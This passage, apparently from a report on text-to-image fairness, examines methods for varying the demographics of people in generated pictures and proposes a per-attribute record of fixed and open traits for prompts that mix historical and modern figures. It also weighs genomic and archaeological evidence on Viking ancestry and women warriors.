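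This argument assumes that each picture's harm can be counted separately, which is often false for an open attribute. A single picture of a white male doctor isn't wrong, and the harm appears only when nearly every doctor pictured is a white man. Random choice is therefore a reasonable way to pick a doctor's race but a poor way to guess whether a user wanted history.

Even for open attributes, separate random draws can give uneven results. If a system picks the gender of each of four doctors with a coin toss, all four will have the same gender one time in eight. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) avoids this with quotas. Its method assigns each picture in a batch to a group so that the totals match a target, and steers the picture toward that group as the model removes the noise. At every step, it reassigns each picture to the group it already resembles most,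 as far as the quotas allow.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gap between target and result for gender, age and race was between 0.56 and 0.75, where 0 is a perfect match. Quotas reduced it to about 0.20. The method can't easily produce people whom the model seldom draws, such as male nurses. All of its targets were equal shares, but *FairGen* (2024) also tested a 20/80 gender split, so a developer needn't always aim for equal numbers.

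### Steering each person separately

Choosing one setting per image fails when people in the same picture need different treatment. For the prompt "a medieval French king greeting a class of modern schoolchildren", suspending the intervention leaves the children to the model's defaults, and applying it may change the king. Applying it at half strength could partly change the king and still leave the children partly to those defaults.

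A rewriting step could describe the king and the children separately, but traits sometimes carry over from one person to another, as OpenAI found with its guitarist and violinist. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, steer each person inside the image model instead. With the model FLUX.1-Dev, which takes 21 steps to make a picture, the method works as follows:

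1. The model runs normally for the first few steps, until rough human shapes have formed.
2. A small added network uses the model's internal activity to find the outline of each person.
3. The system assigns each person one of eight combinations of race and gender at random.
4. For the next six steps, the model makes an extra prediction for each person, using an embedding shifted toward the assigned combination. The system applies the resulting change only inside that person's outline.
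5. The model finishes the picture normally.

The researchers compared this with other methods, using 4,500 pictures per method that showed two to four people in 30 occupations. One of these methods, Embedding Arithmetic, shifts the whole scene toward a single demographic group. In the table, diversity within a picture ranges from 0, when everyone has the same combination of race and gender, to 1, when everyone has a different combination. Skew ranges from 0, when the demographic groups are balanced across all the pictures, to 1, when only one group appears.

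| Method, with FLUX.1-Dev | Diversity within a picture | Race skew overall | Gender skew overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.524 | 0.748 | 0.608 |
| One shift for the whole scene | 0.285 | 0.079 | 0.434 |
| Separate shift for each person | 0.794 | 0.299 | 0.504 |

Shifting the whole scene gave the best overall balance of races, but largely by making the people within each picture more alike. A set of pictures could therefore be balanced overall even if the nurses within each picture were uniform. Steering people separately had the highest diversity on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as well, at 0.832 against 0.549 without steering. In a study, 65 raters favored it for diversity over each of the other methods in about 90% of judgments. It roughly tied with the other methods on matching the prompt, except for Embedding Arithmetic, which it beat easily.

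Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found that FairImagen, one of those other methods, barely changed the balance of races on FLUX.1-Dev but reduced the race skew from 0.615 to 0.385 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. An adjustable method that works on one image model may therefore have almost no effect on another.

Separate steering takes about 1.6 times as long as normal for two people and 2.2 times as long for four. It is also less accurate in larger groups. In one test, software judged that the person's race matched the one assigned for 84% of people in pairs and 64% of people in groups of four.

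The method doesn't account for traits that the prompt specifies. If a user asks for "four male doctors", it still makes some of them women. The researchers suggest adding a component that reads the prompt and turns the steering off for people whose traits the user has specified. The same component could turn it off for the king but leave it on for the children, though nobody has tested that on a scene that mixes historical and modern people. It would also need a way to identify the king, because the network that finds the outlines doesn't do that.

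## Partial specification of fixed and open attributes

A system must determine which traits of each figure are fixed in order to leave a medieval French king unchanged while varying the schoolchildren he greets. A partial specification records this for each attribute of each person, which a single number for the whole scene cannot do.

### The record

The record is a table in which each row covers one attribute of one person or group and lists its status, permitted values, source and confidence. The permitted values determine the status. An attribute is fixed if it has one permitted value, limited to a range if it has several but not all, and open if it has every value the system could draw. For a group, the permitted values can include rough proportions, such as "mostly men".

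Part of the record for the king and the children might look like this, with made-up confidences.

| Figure | Attribute | Status | Permitted values | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | Gender | Fixed | Male | History | 0.99 |
| King | Clothing | Limited | Dress of a medieval French king | History | 0.90 |
| King | Age | Open | Any, since France had boy kings | None | 0.80 |
| Children | Age | Limited | School age | Prompt | 0.99 |
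| Children | Clothing | Limited | Present-day school clothes | Prompt | 0.95 |
| Children | Ancestry | Open | Any | None | 0.97 |

The source can be the prompt, history or genre, and it determines what can override the row. Horns on a cartoon Viking's helmet come from the genre, so if the user switches to "gritty concept art", the system should drop them but keep any constraint that came from the prompt.

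Each row's confidence is the probability that the row is right, so it can differ between attributes of the same person. A developer can apply the cost rule row by row, using the probability that the attribute is not open. The threshold for a belt buckle can differ from the one for a person's ancestry. A prompt with two readings, such as "Roman soldiers outside the Colosseum", needs a record for each reading.

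Developers already use similar records to label training pictures. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes image captions written as structured data, with one record per subject and fields for clothing, gender and skin tone. A plain-language caption then summarizes the fields. Those records describe finished pictures, so their fields don't need a status or a source. A record written before the picture exists needs both, because it has to leave some fields undecided and give a reason for the others.

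### From prompt to checked picture

For "guests at a Viking costume party", a system could build and use the record in six steps:

1. Find the people. The prompt mentions guests and implies a host.
2. Separate each person from any part they play. The guests are people of today, and "Viking" is the part.
3. List the attributes of each person and of the setting.
4. Give each attribute a status, permitted values, a source and a confidence.
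5. Pick values for the open attributes, and for limited ones within their range, and write them into the prompt.
6. Compare the finished picture with the record, and fix or redraw it if something important is wrong.

The system should finish the fourth step before it adds any diversity instruction. Wan and colleagues tried to protect historical facts by having a language model reason step by step about prompts that came with such an instruction. Even when the model correctly concluded that only men took part in an event, it could then plan how to change that fact.

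This step also combines knowledge with judgment. The signers of the Declaration of Independence were white men, but deciding whether children playing them should look like them takes judgment. Zhang and colleagues left factual questions out of their tests because a wrong answer could mean either that the model lacked the fact or that it misjudged when groups should be treated differently. A developer who stores the fact separately from the attribute's status as fixed or open can see which of the two was wrong.

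The fifth step tells the system to write a value into the prompt because an image model seldom varies an attribute that the prompt leaves open. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 pictures of people in 92 jobs with four models. The prompts gave no context, a context related to the job or an unrelated one. Every model showed dancers as women in 98% to 100% of the pictures and carpenters as men in 97% to 100%, and the context made little difference. A costume-party setting may therefore do little to weaken the association between "Viking" and a bearded white man, although the study didn't include historical figures.

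The record could also supply each person's race and gender to Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's steering method, which lets a developer override its random choices.

For the last step, narrow questions are better than a general one about historical accuracy. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests this with 1,600 pairs of historical images, where one image in each pair has an added modern object. The 18 vision-language models it tested often saw the object but failed to judge that it didn't fit the period and country, and the open-source models did this most. With a record, the checker only has to answer "Is anyone wearing a wristwatch?", and the system can compare the answer with the permitted values. *Synthetic History* (2025) uses such questions to find anachronisms in pictures of past eras. *FAGER* (2026) also uses the results of a factual check to improve the picture. The improvement was substantial,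 but it was measured with FAGER itself.

### The Viking prompts, attribute by attribute

The next table applies the record to the four mixed prompts and to a purely historical one. An asterisk marks a judgment that reasonable people disagree about.

| Prompt | Clothing | Equipment | Setting | Ancestry | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vikings landing at Lindisfarne in 793" | Limited: wool tunics and cloaks, no horns | Limited: longships, spears, axes, shields | Fixed: the island's shore | Limited: mostly Scandinavian* | Limited: mostly or only men* |
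| "A Viking astronaut" | Limited: a spacesuit, with or without Norse details | Limited: space gear, perhaps an axe | Limited: anywhere an astronaut might be | Limited for a Norse seafarer, open for a modern astronaut* | Open* |
| "A city in a world where Norse settlement in North America lasted" | Limited: depends on the date* | Limited: depends on the date* | Limited: North America, with buildings that fit the date | Limited: Norse, Indigenous and mixed, others with a reason* | Open, with women and men both present |
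| "Guests at a Viking costume party" | Limited: anything on the theme, horns included | Limited: toy weapons, drinks | Limited: a present-day party | Open | Open |
| "Reenactors at a Viking festival" | Limited: replicas of Norse dress* | Limited: replicas and camping gear | Limited: a present-day festival | Open* | Open* |

Only one of the 25 cells is simply fixed. Most are limited to a range, which an on/off gate cannot express. Only the costume party has no disputed cells.

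For Lindisfarne, people can disagree about how firmly the historical record fixes an attribute, and more historical research could help. For the astronaut, they can disagree about what the prompt describes, and asking the user could help. For the reenactors, they may agree on both the record and the prompt and still disagree about whether a picture of a hobby should resemble the past or the hobbyists. Neither research nor asking the user would settle this in general, although a user can decide it for one picture.

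The table also relies on the reader to choose details it doesn't specify. "Limited: mostly Scandinavian" leaves hair color, build and scars open. A system that read the row as describing the stereotypical Viking would make every raider tall and blond, which the row doesn't require.

### DivBench

The closest tested method is in *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025), where a language model selects which attributes to vary before the image model generates an image. The paper also introduces DivBench, a small benchmark that penalizes both over-diversification and under-diversification.

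DivBench has 60 short descriptions of people in three lists of 20. One list has no assigned attribute and includes "farmer", "CEO" and "pirate". Another has an assigned gender ("pope", "actress", "Wehrmacht soldier"), and the third has an assigned race ("Maasai person", "samurai", "Viking"). An assignment can be based on the meaning of a word, an institution's rules or records of a group's members. For example, Friedrich and colleagues looked up every king of France in Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, found that all were men, and assigned "male".

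They generated 100 pictures for each description. A vision-language model, LLaVA, then labeled the people as female or male and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western. The two main scores are

precision = correct labels / labels that appear in the pictures

recall = correct labels that appear / labels that should appear.

If every farmer is a man, precision for gender is 1 because the only label that appears is correct, but recall is 1/2 because "female" is missing. If the popes include both men and women, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. Low precision therefore indicates over-diversification, and low recall indicates under-diversification.

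A third score, F1, combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is about 0.67 for both the farmers and the popes, so it weights the two errors equally. A developer who thinks a female pope does nine times as much harm as a set of male farmers should look at precision and recall separately. Taken literally, the formulas also ignore how often each label appears, so one woman among 100 farmers would raise recall for gender to 1.

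Most of the nine image models had high precision and low recall. They rarely put in people who didn't belong, but showed a narrow range of people where the range should have been wide. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the best recall and F1, but it over-diversified more than the others.

Friedrich and colleagues then compared three ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5:

- Random steering pushes the picture toward a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt describes.
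- Context-aware steering pushes only on the attributes that a language model has left open, and keeps the prompt as it was.
- Prompt rewriting adds the language model's choice of attributes to the prompt.

For both context-aware methods, the language model (Llama 3) filled in the missing gender and descent in a sentence about the face of, say, a pope. It did this several times for each prompt, and the most common answer became the record.

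Prompt rewriting had the highest precision and recall, ahead of context-aware steering, Firefly and the unmodified model. Random steering had lower precision because it also changed people whose attributes were assigned. Both context-aware methods had a better F1 than random steering. So a record with just two attributes, gender and descent, reduced under-diversification without the errors of a blanket instruction. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that writing the attributes out works well because image models do better with a word that names a gender, such as "firewoman", than with one that only implies it, such as "pope".

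The result supports partial specification, but only for simple cases. Each DivBench prompt describes one type of person, and none describes a costume party or a tenth-century astronaut. The record had no rows for clothing or setting and no source for its constraints. The image models are also at least a generation old.

### Labels that depend on the scene

Several of DivBench's labels are debatable, and a system loses points when it correctly disagrees with a bad one. "Roman legionary" has an assigned race, although the army recruited across an empire that included North Africa and Syria. "Suffragette" does too, although Sophia Duleep Singh, a daughter of the last maharaja of the Punjab, campaigned for the vote in London. "Olympic medal winner" also has an assigned race, for no clear reason. "Witch" has an assigned gender, though courts also convicted men of witchcraft. "Sumo wrestler" has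 no assigned attribute, even though professional sumo excludes women and the benchmark counts institutional rules as a reason to assign a gender.

Other entries are odd because each description appears on only one list. "Wehrmacht soldier" is on the gender list, although the public outcry over Gemini's soldiers was about race. "Maharaja" is also on the gender list, although Friedrich and colleagues give it as an example of a group defined as Indian. "Maharani" is on the race list. The lists alone don't show how the benchmark treats a maharaja's race or a maharani's gender.

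The four race labels also omit Middle Eastern people, so it isn't clear which label a "sheikha" or a "desert nomad" should get. They omit Indigenous Americans too, so the benchmark couldn't score a prompt about a lasting Norse city in North America even if somebody added one.

Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are simplified and that other choices would be valid. DivBench attaches each label to a word, which is a deeper problem for mixed prompts. It labels "President of the United States" male because every president so far has been a man. That label is right for a picture of past presidents but wrong for "the president of the United States in 2080". Similarly, "Viking" should have one record for a scene at Lindisfarne and another for a costume party.

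### What majority voting throws away

Suppose the language model describes "a Viking astronaut" ten times. Six descriptions specify that the astronaut is Scandinavian, and four allow any ancestry. Majority voting records the ancestry as Scandinavian, just as it would if all ten had specified it.

The system could keep the vote share, 0.6, and use it as the confidence for that row. The stock-image product, with a threshold of 0.8, would then vary the astronaut's ancestry, but would hold it fixed if the vote had been unanimous. A general chatbot with a threshold of 0.5 would hold it fixed in both cases.

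The votes must be on whether the attribute is fixed or open. If six descriptions of a farmer mention a man and four mention a woman, the split suggests that the attribute is open and that the model mentions men slightly more often, not that there is a 60% chance that farmers must be men. The system should therefore request the full set of permitted values each time and count how often the set excludes a value.

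Some research supports using vote shares this way. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) treats agreement between a model's answers as a built-in measure of confidence, because it tends to rise with accuracy on math and trivia questions. But Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found it much less reliable on harder questions. Across 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, with 50 answers per question in each run, the correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the answers from the largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases.

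Asking the model to state its confidence as a number may work better. On 100 trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for another. Agreement with three extra answers reached only 0.77 and 0.79. However, Ding found no clear winner between the two methods on 50 science questions.

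Unanimous errors are the main danger for a historical record. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra answers supported 6 of the 17 wrong answers. A language model that has learned the popular image of Vikings could describe a blond man ten times out of ten, giving a vote share of 1. Vote shares are still worth keeping because they take no extra work once the system has collected the votes, but a developer should compare them with people's judgments before relying on them.

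### Gaps in the list and links between its rows

A natural objection to the record is that nobody can list every attribute. A costume party has hairstyles, tattoos, wheelchairs, shoes and wallpaper, so a system that lists five attributes omits most of what people will see.

Earlier systems let a person or a model extend the list. *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) has a language model suggest attributes to diversify, and possible values for each, based on the prompt's subject. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) lets users describe in their own words what should vary. For the same picture of people around a table, one user asked for different laptops and camera angles, and another asked for different ethnicities. For each request, a language model then wrote a set of prompts that varied what the user had asked for and otherwise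 kept to the original.

With four image models, this raised variety in the requested attribute to about 2.3 times its usual level, while the match to the original prompt fell by less than 2% on average. When Khanuja and colleagues trained the language model only to maximize variety, the pictures stopped following the prompt. When they added a penalty only for departing from the prompt, the prompts grew to an average of 123 words and included changes nobody had asked for. In a mixed scene, such extra detail could easily alter something that should have stayed fixed.

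So a fixed list isn't necessary, and a short list does little harm if the system leaves unlisted attributes alone. The image model's defaults then determine those attributes, as they would have without a record. That is acceptable for wallpaper but less so for disability or age, which a developer may want on every list.

Another objection is that the rows depend on one another. A group of eight reenactors can be half women and half Black, and still consist of four white men and four Black women. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's pictures of people at work were nearly balanced by gender, but across ten combinations of race and gender, the balance was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 means all ten are equally common. Training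 the model on the combinations raised this to 0.75.

History creates stronger links between attributes. The ancestry of people in the Norse city depends on the date, and a woman in the ranks at Antietam would usually have had to look like a young man. If the system picks each value separately, it can produce combinations that don't fit the history, even though each value is allowed in its own row.

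The remedy is to add a field listing what each row depends on, and to choose each row's value after the values it depends on. For the Norse city, the system would choose the date first, then the inhabitants' ancestry, and then their clothes. Belief graphs, which some systems use to decide what to ask the user, can store these dependencies. The extra field makes the record harder to write and read, but the dependencies exist even if the record omits them.

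Onoda and colleagues gave every combination an equal target, which they acknowledge doesn't suit prompts whose context implies a particular group. A record could supply a different target for each prompt. Their training method allows unequal weights, but they didn't tune them.

### Errors that add up

A longer record is more likely to contain an error. If a picture has four people with five attributes each, and each row is right 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole record is right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Errors in the early steps also cause later ones. If the system mistakes the costume party for a Viking feast, it will get nearly every later row wrong.

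For purely historical prompts, reliability is a good argument for using a single on/off gate instead of separate rows for race and gender. If the gate recognizes the signing of the Declaration of Independence 95% of the time, it protects the signers' race and gender together 95% of the time. Two separate rows, each 95% reliable, would both be right only about 90% of the time if their errors are independent.

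The argument is weaker for mixed prompts. At 95% reliability, the 20 rows contain one mistake on average, and it may involve a minor attribute such as a belt. An on/off gate that suspends the intervention for the costume party makes eight mistakes, because it gets the status of both ancestry and gender wrong for each of the four guests. It may be sensible to use a quick test for purely historical or purely modern prompts and the record for the rest.

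Checking the picture catches some errors but introduces others. Kolli and colleagues used a language model to read attributes from pictures. Its readings matched the attributes named in the prompt about 90% of the time, and the image model may have caused some of the mismatches. A system that redraws a picture after any mismatch will reject 88% of flawless pictures with 20 attributes if its checker misreads each attribute 10% of the time. It would do better to redraw only when a high-confidence fixed attribute appears wrong.

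Later stages can also override a correct record of fixed and open attributes. Some systems generate several pictures and choose the best with a reward model, which scores image quality. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimizing pictures for such scores changed demographic traits that the prompt had left open, often toward particular groups. A system could generate pictures with a varied set of party guests, then lose most of that variety when it selects the highest-scoring ones. The check should therefore cover the pictures the user receives.

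### Race as a fixed field

The most serious objection is moral, because a system that writes "race: fixed" beside "Viking" may turn a rough generalization into a rule and repeat it in millions of pictures. Wang and colleagues, who argue that models should recognize relevant group differences, warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation "essentializes group differences as rigid and legitimate". DivBench's lists show how easily this happens, since they imply that every suffragette and every Roman legionary belonged to one race.

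Attaching constraints to scenes rather than to kinds of people is part of the solution. "Most of the people who landed at Lindisfarne in 793 came from Scandinavia" is a claim about an event, which evidence can support or undermine, whereas "Vikings are white" is a claim about a kind of person. The Lindisfarne claim also concerns ancestry, which historians study, rather than the four or five crude categories used by face-analysis software. For most crowds, "limited, with these proportions" will be more accurate than "fixed".

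The source field gives further protection. If a row is supported only by how Vikings look in films, its source is genre. A developer could let genre determine helmets but never ancestry.

An on/off gate that suspends the intervention for the word "Viking" makes the same assumption without recording it. With a written record, a historian or an auditor can object to a particular row. But this helps only if somebody reads the records. Otherwise, a language model will keep making thousands of small decisions about race, and the neat format may make them look better founded than they are.

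### A test for mixed prompts

No published benchmark appears to score who is shown in pictures from mixed prompts, though several come close. *Synthetic History* compares the people in 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in past periods with a language model's estimate of who would plausibly have been there, but all its prompts are purely historical. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) has one question about period accuracy and another about how well a picture combines surreal elements. *UniGenBench++* (2025) includes a mixed prompt for a modern library with elements of the Forbidden City, but it mentions no people. *Breaking Common Sense* (2023) includes a picture of Albert Einstein holding a smartphone, but it tests whether models can understand such pictures, not draw them.

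One case in *ToolArtist* (2026) has a ten-point checklist for an image of a working woman walking home through Whitechapel in 1889. The points include cobblestones, gas lamps and a patched dress, but none is about the woman's ancestry. The best of the three systems compared met six of the ten.

A small test could use pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail under test. *CDH-Bench* (2026) takes this approach with pictures. The table gives four possible pairs.

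| Prompt | Near-identical prompt | Should change | Should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Vikings landing on a beach" | "People dressed as Vikings landing on a beach" | Ancestry and gender become open | Viking theme of the clothes |
| "A Viking steering a longship" | "A Viking steering a spaceship" | Equipment and setting | Ancestry (disputed) |
| "A Norse village in Newfoundland in 1020" | "A Norse village in Newfoundland in 1520" | Ancestry, clothing and buildings | Coastline |
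| "The signing of the Declaration of Independence" | "The signing of the Declaration of Independence in a school play" | Age, race and gender of the signers | Eighteenth-century costume |

A system would pass a pair only if it handled both prompts correctly. A system that always applied the diversity intervention would fail the historical prompt in the first and last pairs, and one that never applied it would probably fail the other prompt in those pairs.

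Before seeing any pictures, annotators would mark each attribute of each prompt as fixed, limited or open and list the permitted values. They will often disagree. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters gave 31,980 judgments of possible harm in 1,000 pictures, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that experts disagreed with a more diverse group of raters especially often about images that reflected bias. A panel of only historians might therefore label attributes quite differently from a broader one.

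The scoring can keep this disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. For a given attribute, let f be the share of annotators who marked it as fixed or limited, and v the share of pictures that fall outside the values those annotators permitted. Let n measure how narrow the pictures are, from 0 when all possible values are equally common to 1 when only one appears. The penalty is

f × v + (1 − f) × n.

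The first term measures over-diversification and the second measures under-diversification. Suppose 30% of annotators think the people in "reenactors at a Viking festival" should all be men, and the rest leave gender open. A system that draws only men gets a penalty of 0.7, and one that draws equal numbers of men and women gets 0.15. If 90% of annotators wanted only men at Lindisfarne, the same two systems would get 0.1 and 0.45. When an attribute has two possible values, showing only one gets a lower penalty than an even split if more than two thirds of annotators call the attribute fixed. A developer who thinks one error is worse can give its term a larger weight.

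Raters should judge one attribute at a time, as in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025). Otherwise they might mistake varied costumes for varied people. The test should also score the record itself, by comparing its confidence that an attribute is fixed or limited with f, and should include separate questions to the language model about the relevant historical facts. These checks could show whether a wrong picture came from missing knowledge, a poor judgment about the prompt or an image model that did not follow its instructions.

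With 40 pairs and 20 pictures per prompt, each system would need to generate 1,600 pictures, which is cheap. If a group makes up 10% of the people drawn and each picture shows one person, 20 pictures have an 88% chance of including that group at least once. The annotators would cost more, since 30 people labeling five attributes for 80 prompts would make 12,000 judgments. Even with that many annotators, if 21 of the 30 call an attribute open, the true share in the wider population could be between about 52% and 83%.

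## How firmly the historical record fixes an attribute

Annotators mark an attribute as fixed based on historical evidence, which is much better for some people than for others. George Washington's portraits leave no doubt about his race or gender. But the evidence on whether a Viking raiding party could include a woman comes from a small number of graves and depends on how archaeologists interpret them. An attribute can therefore be more or less fixed, and a system has to judge how fixed it is before it can fill in a row's permitted values and confidence.

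### From a named person to a whole population

The strength of the evidence depends partly on the kind of subject the prompt names.

| Subject | Example | Main evidence | What often stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person | George Washington | Portraits, letters, descriptions by people who met him | Small details of appearance |
| A rule-bound office | A medieval pope | A rule about who could hold it, and a list of holders | Traits the rule doesn't cover |
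| A documented group | The signers of the Declaration of Independence | A list of members | Whether the list describes everyone correctly |
| A loosely defined population | Vikings, medieval blacksmiths | Graves, scattered documents, later stories | Who counts as a member, and in what proportions |

Historical figures known by name may still have poorly documented traits. Cleopatra's ancestry, for example, is uncertain. A gate that treats every trait of a named person as fixed will assign too much certainty to the traits of many ancient figures.

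A rule is useful because it also applies to invented people. Church law lets only men become pope, so an invented pope in a medieval fantasy should be a man unless the user asks for something else. The rule doesn't restrict ancestry, though, and Victor I, a second-century pope, came from Roman Africa. The US presidency has no rule about gender, so its all-male history doesn't limit an invented future president.

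A list can establish a trait for everyone on it, as it does for the signers, but it can also be wrong about that trait. Army rolls, for example, recorded the women soldiers at Antietam as men.

Vikings and medieval blacksmiths are harder still, because nobody kept a full list of either and scholars disagree about who counts as a Viking.

### The ancestry of Vikings

In *Population genomics of the Viking world*, Margaryan, Lawson and colleagues (2020) sequenced DNA from the remains of 442 people found across Europe and Greenland. The oldest lived in the Bronze Age and the most recent around 1600, so not all of them were Vikings. They compared these genomes with those of more than a thousand other ancient people and several thousand living people.

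Viking Age Scandinavians largely descended from the Iron Age populations before them. Those who went abroad mostly followed routes historians already knew: Danes to England, Swedes to the Baltic, and Norwegians to Ireland, Iceland and Greenland. This fits the "mostly Scandinavian" entry for the raiders at Lindisfarne.

There were also exceptions. Two people in Orkney had Scandinavian-style burials but were genetically similar to today's Irish and Scottish populations. Two more in Orkney and five in Scandinavia had about half Scandinavian ancestry. At least five people in Denmark and southern Sweden had mostly southern European ancestry. Margaryan and colleagues conclude that a person could have a Viking identity without Scandinavian ancestry.

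That conclusion depends on what makes someone a Viking. The researchers point out that Scandinavians of the time had no common word for their shared identity. Many historians reserve "Viking" for people who went raiding. A Norse burial in Orkney doesn't show that the dead person ever did, and is better evidence of the customs of the people who dug the grave.

One of the study's more surprising cases has since become doubtful. Two people from northern Norway had ancestry similar to that of the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and neighboring parts of Finland and Russia. In *Bioarchaeological analysis illustrates the life of a 16th-century Sámi individual*, Peltola, Nordfors and colleagues (2026) compared one of them with a Sámi man buried in Finland around 1600. Relatives share long stretches of identical DNA, which break up over the generations. This person and the Sámi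 man shared far too much for people who supposedly lived about 800 years apart. The supposed Viking's bones also had no radiocarbon date and were partly mixed with other remains in storage. Peltola and colleagues think this person probably didn't live in the Viking Age, though they accept that Scandinavians and Sámi had children together by then.

The Sámi man's DNA also shows why a record should keep ancestry separate from appearance. He probably had fair skin, blue eyes and dark hair, so he might not have stood out among Scandinavians despite his different ancestry.

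Most of the outside ancestry that Margaryan and colleagues found in Scandinavia came from elsewhere in Europe, and face-analysis software would probably label nearly all of these people white. The findings support more variety in hair and complexion than the stereotype of the blond Viking suggests. Genes linked to pigmentation have also diverged between populations over the past thousand years, so today's Scandinavians are an imperfect guide to how Vikings looked. But the study gives little support to the racially varied Vikings that Gemini drew. Scandinavian traders had links to the Byzantine Empire and the Caliphate, so a few people may have come from much farther away, and a sample of a few hundred skeletons could easily include none of them.

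The right range also depends on the place. Inland and northern Scandinavia were fairly uniform, while the coasts and islands along the trade routes were much more mixed. On the Swedish island of Gotland, Danish, British and Finnish ancestry were more common than Swedish. *High-resolution genomic history of early medieval Europe* reports that by the eighth century people in Denmark had central European ancestry that people there had lacked a few hundred years earlier. A picture of a market on Gotland should therefore show a wider range of people than one of a farm in inland Norway.

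Neither study gives a developer a percentage for "Vikings", because researchers can only sequence bones that survived, were excavated and still contain DNA, and those bones are far from a random sample.

### Who went on the raids

For the prompt "Vikings landing at Lindisfarne in 793", some of the best evidence comes from Salme, Estonia, where 41 men from Sweden were buried in two boats, with expensive weapons, nearly half a century before the raid. They had died violently, on either a raid or a diplomatic mission. Margaryan and colleagues examined the genomes of 34 of the men. Four were brothers, buried side by side, and a fifth was related to one of them. The group's ancestry was fairly uniform by Viking Age standards.

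If the dead at execution sites in Dorset and Oxford were captured raiders, as some archaeologists believe, the remains suggest that their parties combined people of Danish, Norwegian and probably British or Irish ancestry.

Salme also provides evidence about the raiders' gender, but "mostly or only men" is about as precise as that evidence allows. If one raider in 20 had been a woman, a randomly chosen group of 41 would still include no women about 12% of the time (0.95⁴¹). Real crews also weren't chosen at random, as the four brothers show.

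The genomes are also relevant to the invented Norse city in North America. Norse settlers lived in Greenland from about 980 to 1440. Their remains show a mixture of Scandinavian and British or Irish ancestry, with no sign of Inuit, earlier Arctic or Native American ancestry. Margaryan and colleagues infer that the settlers had few or no children with these groups. A colony farther south would have had many more neighbors, so its people could still have mixed with them. But the inference that there was little or no mixing in Greenland over four and a half centuries makes a mostly Scandinavian city more plausible.

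### The Birka grave

Birka was a trading town in eastern Sweden with more than 3,000 known graves. In 1878 an excavator opened one of them, Bj 581, which held a sword, an axe, a spear, armor-piercing arrows, a battle knife, two shields, two horses and a full set of gaming pieces. For most of the next century and a half, archaeologists took it for a model example of a high-ranking male warrior's burial.

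An examination of the bones in the 1970s identified the skeleton as female, but researchers couldn't securely connect the bones to the grave. A later study reached the same result from the shape of the hip and jaw and estimated the person's age at over 30. Hedenstierna-Jonson, Kjellström and colleagues then tested DNA from a tooth and an upper arm bone for *A female Viking warrior confirmed by genomics* (2017). They found 248,170 fragments that matched the X chromosome and 247 that matched the Y. The Y fragments made up about 0.1% of the two combined, and the method classifies anyone at or below 1.6% as female.

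The sex of the skeleton is now about as certain as this kind of evidence can make it. Most of the dispute has been about whether she was a warrior. The weapons could have been heirlooms or symbols of her family's rank, or they could have belonged to a second person once buried in the grave. Her bones also show no wounds.

Hedenstierna-Jonson and colleagues answer that the objects were arranged around her body, and that the grave held nothing typical of a woman's burial. Wounds are rare at Birka anyway, and only 2 of 49 confirmed men had blade injuries. They also argue that archaeologists should interpret weapons the same way whatever the skeleton's sex, and nobody had doubted that this person was a warrior while they thought the bones were a man's. The point about consistency is fair, but someone could also apply it by becoming more cautious about the men.

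The stories about warrior women don't help much. Jesch, in *Viking ‘warrior women’*, traces those told by the Danish historian Saxo Grammaticus around 1200 more to classical myths of the Amazons than to real women of the Viking Age. Price, Hedenstierna-Jonson and colleagues, in *Viking warrior women*, re-examined the grave after the public debate. In a passage quoted on a Princeton University page, they suggest that she "may have taken on a man's social role while retaining a female identity", but DNA can't show whether she did.

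Even if she was a warrior, one grave can't show how common such women were. Hedenstierna-Jonson and colleagues count it as one of three known cases in which a woman had a warrior's burial with no sign of female dress or goods. Similar burials also seem rare elsewhere. In *‘But no living man am I’*, Tihanyi, Maár and colleagues (2024) describe the first known burial of a woman with a weapon in the tenth-century Carpathian Basin, in and around modern Hungary.

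For a prompt such as "a Viking warrior", this evidence supports the entry "limited: mostly men", with less confidence than the entry for a pope. Showing one woman among many warriors is defensible, but making half of them women goes well beyond the evidence. If a user asks for a female Viking warrior, the system has no historical reason to refuse or treat the request as fantasy. It should probably give her the same gear as the men, since that is what the grave contained.

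### Women at the forge

When Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen on the prompt "a middle ages blacksmith", they thought the context justified the mostly male results. Most medieval smiths were men, but the evidence for female smiths is more direct than the evidence for female Viking warriors, because some of it names a woman and the work she did.

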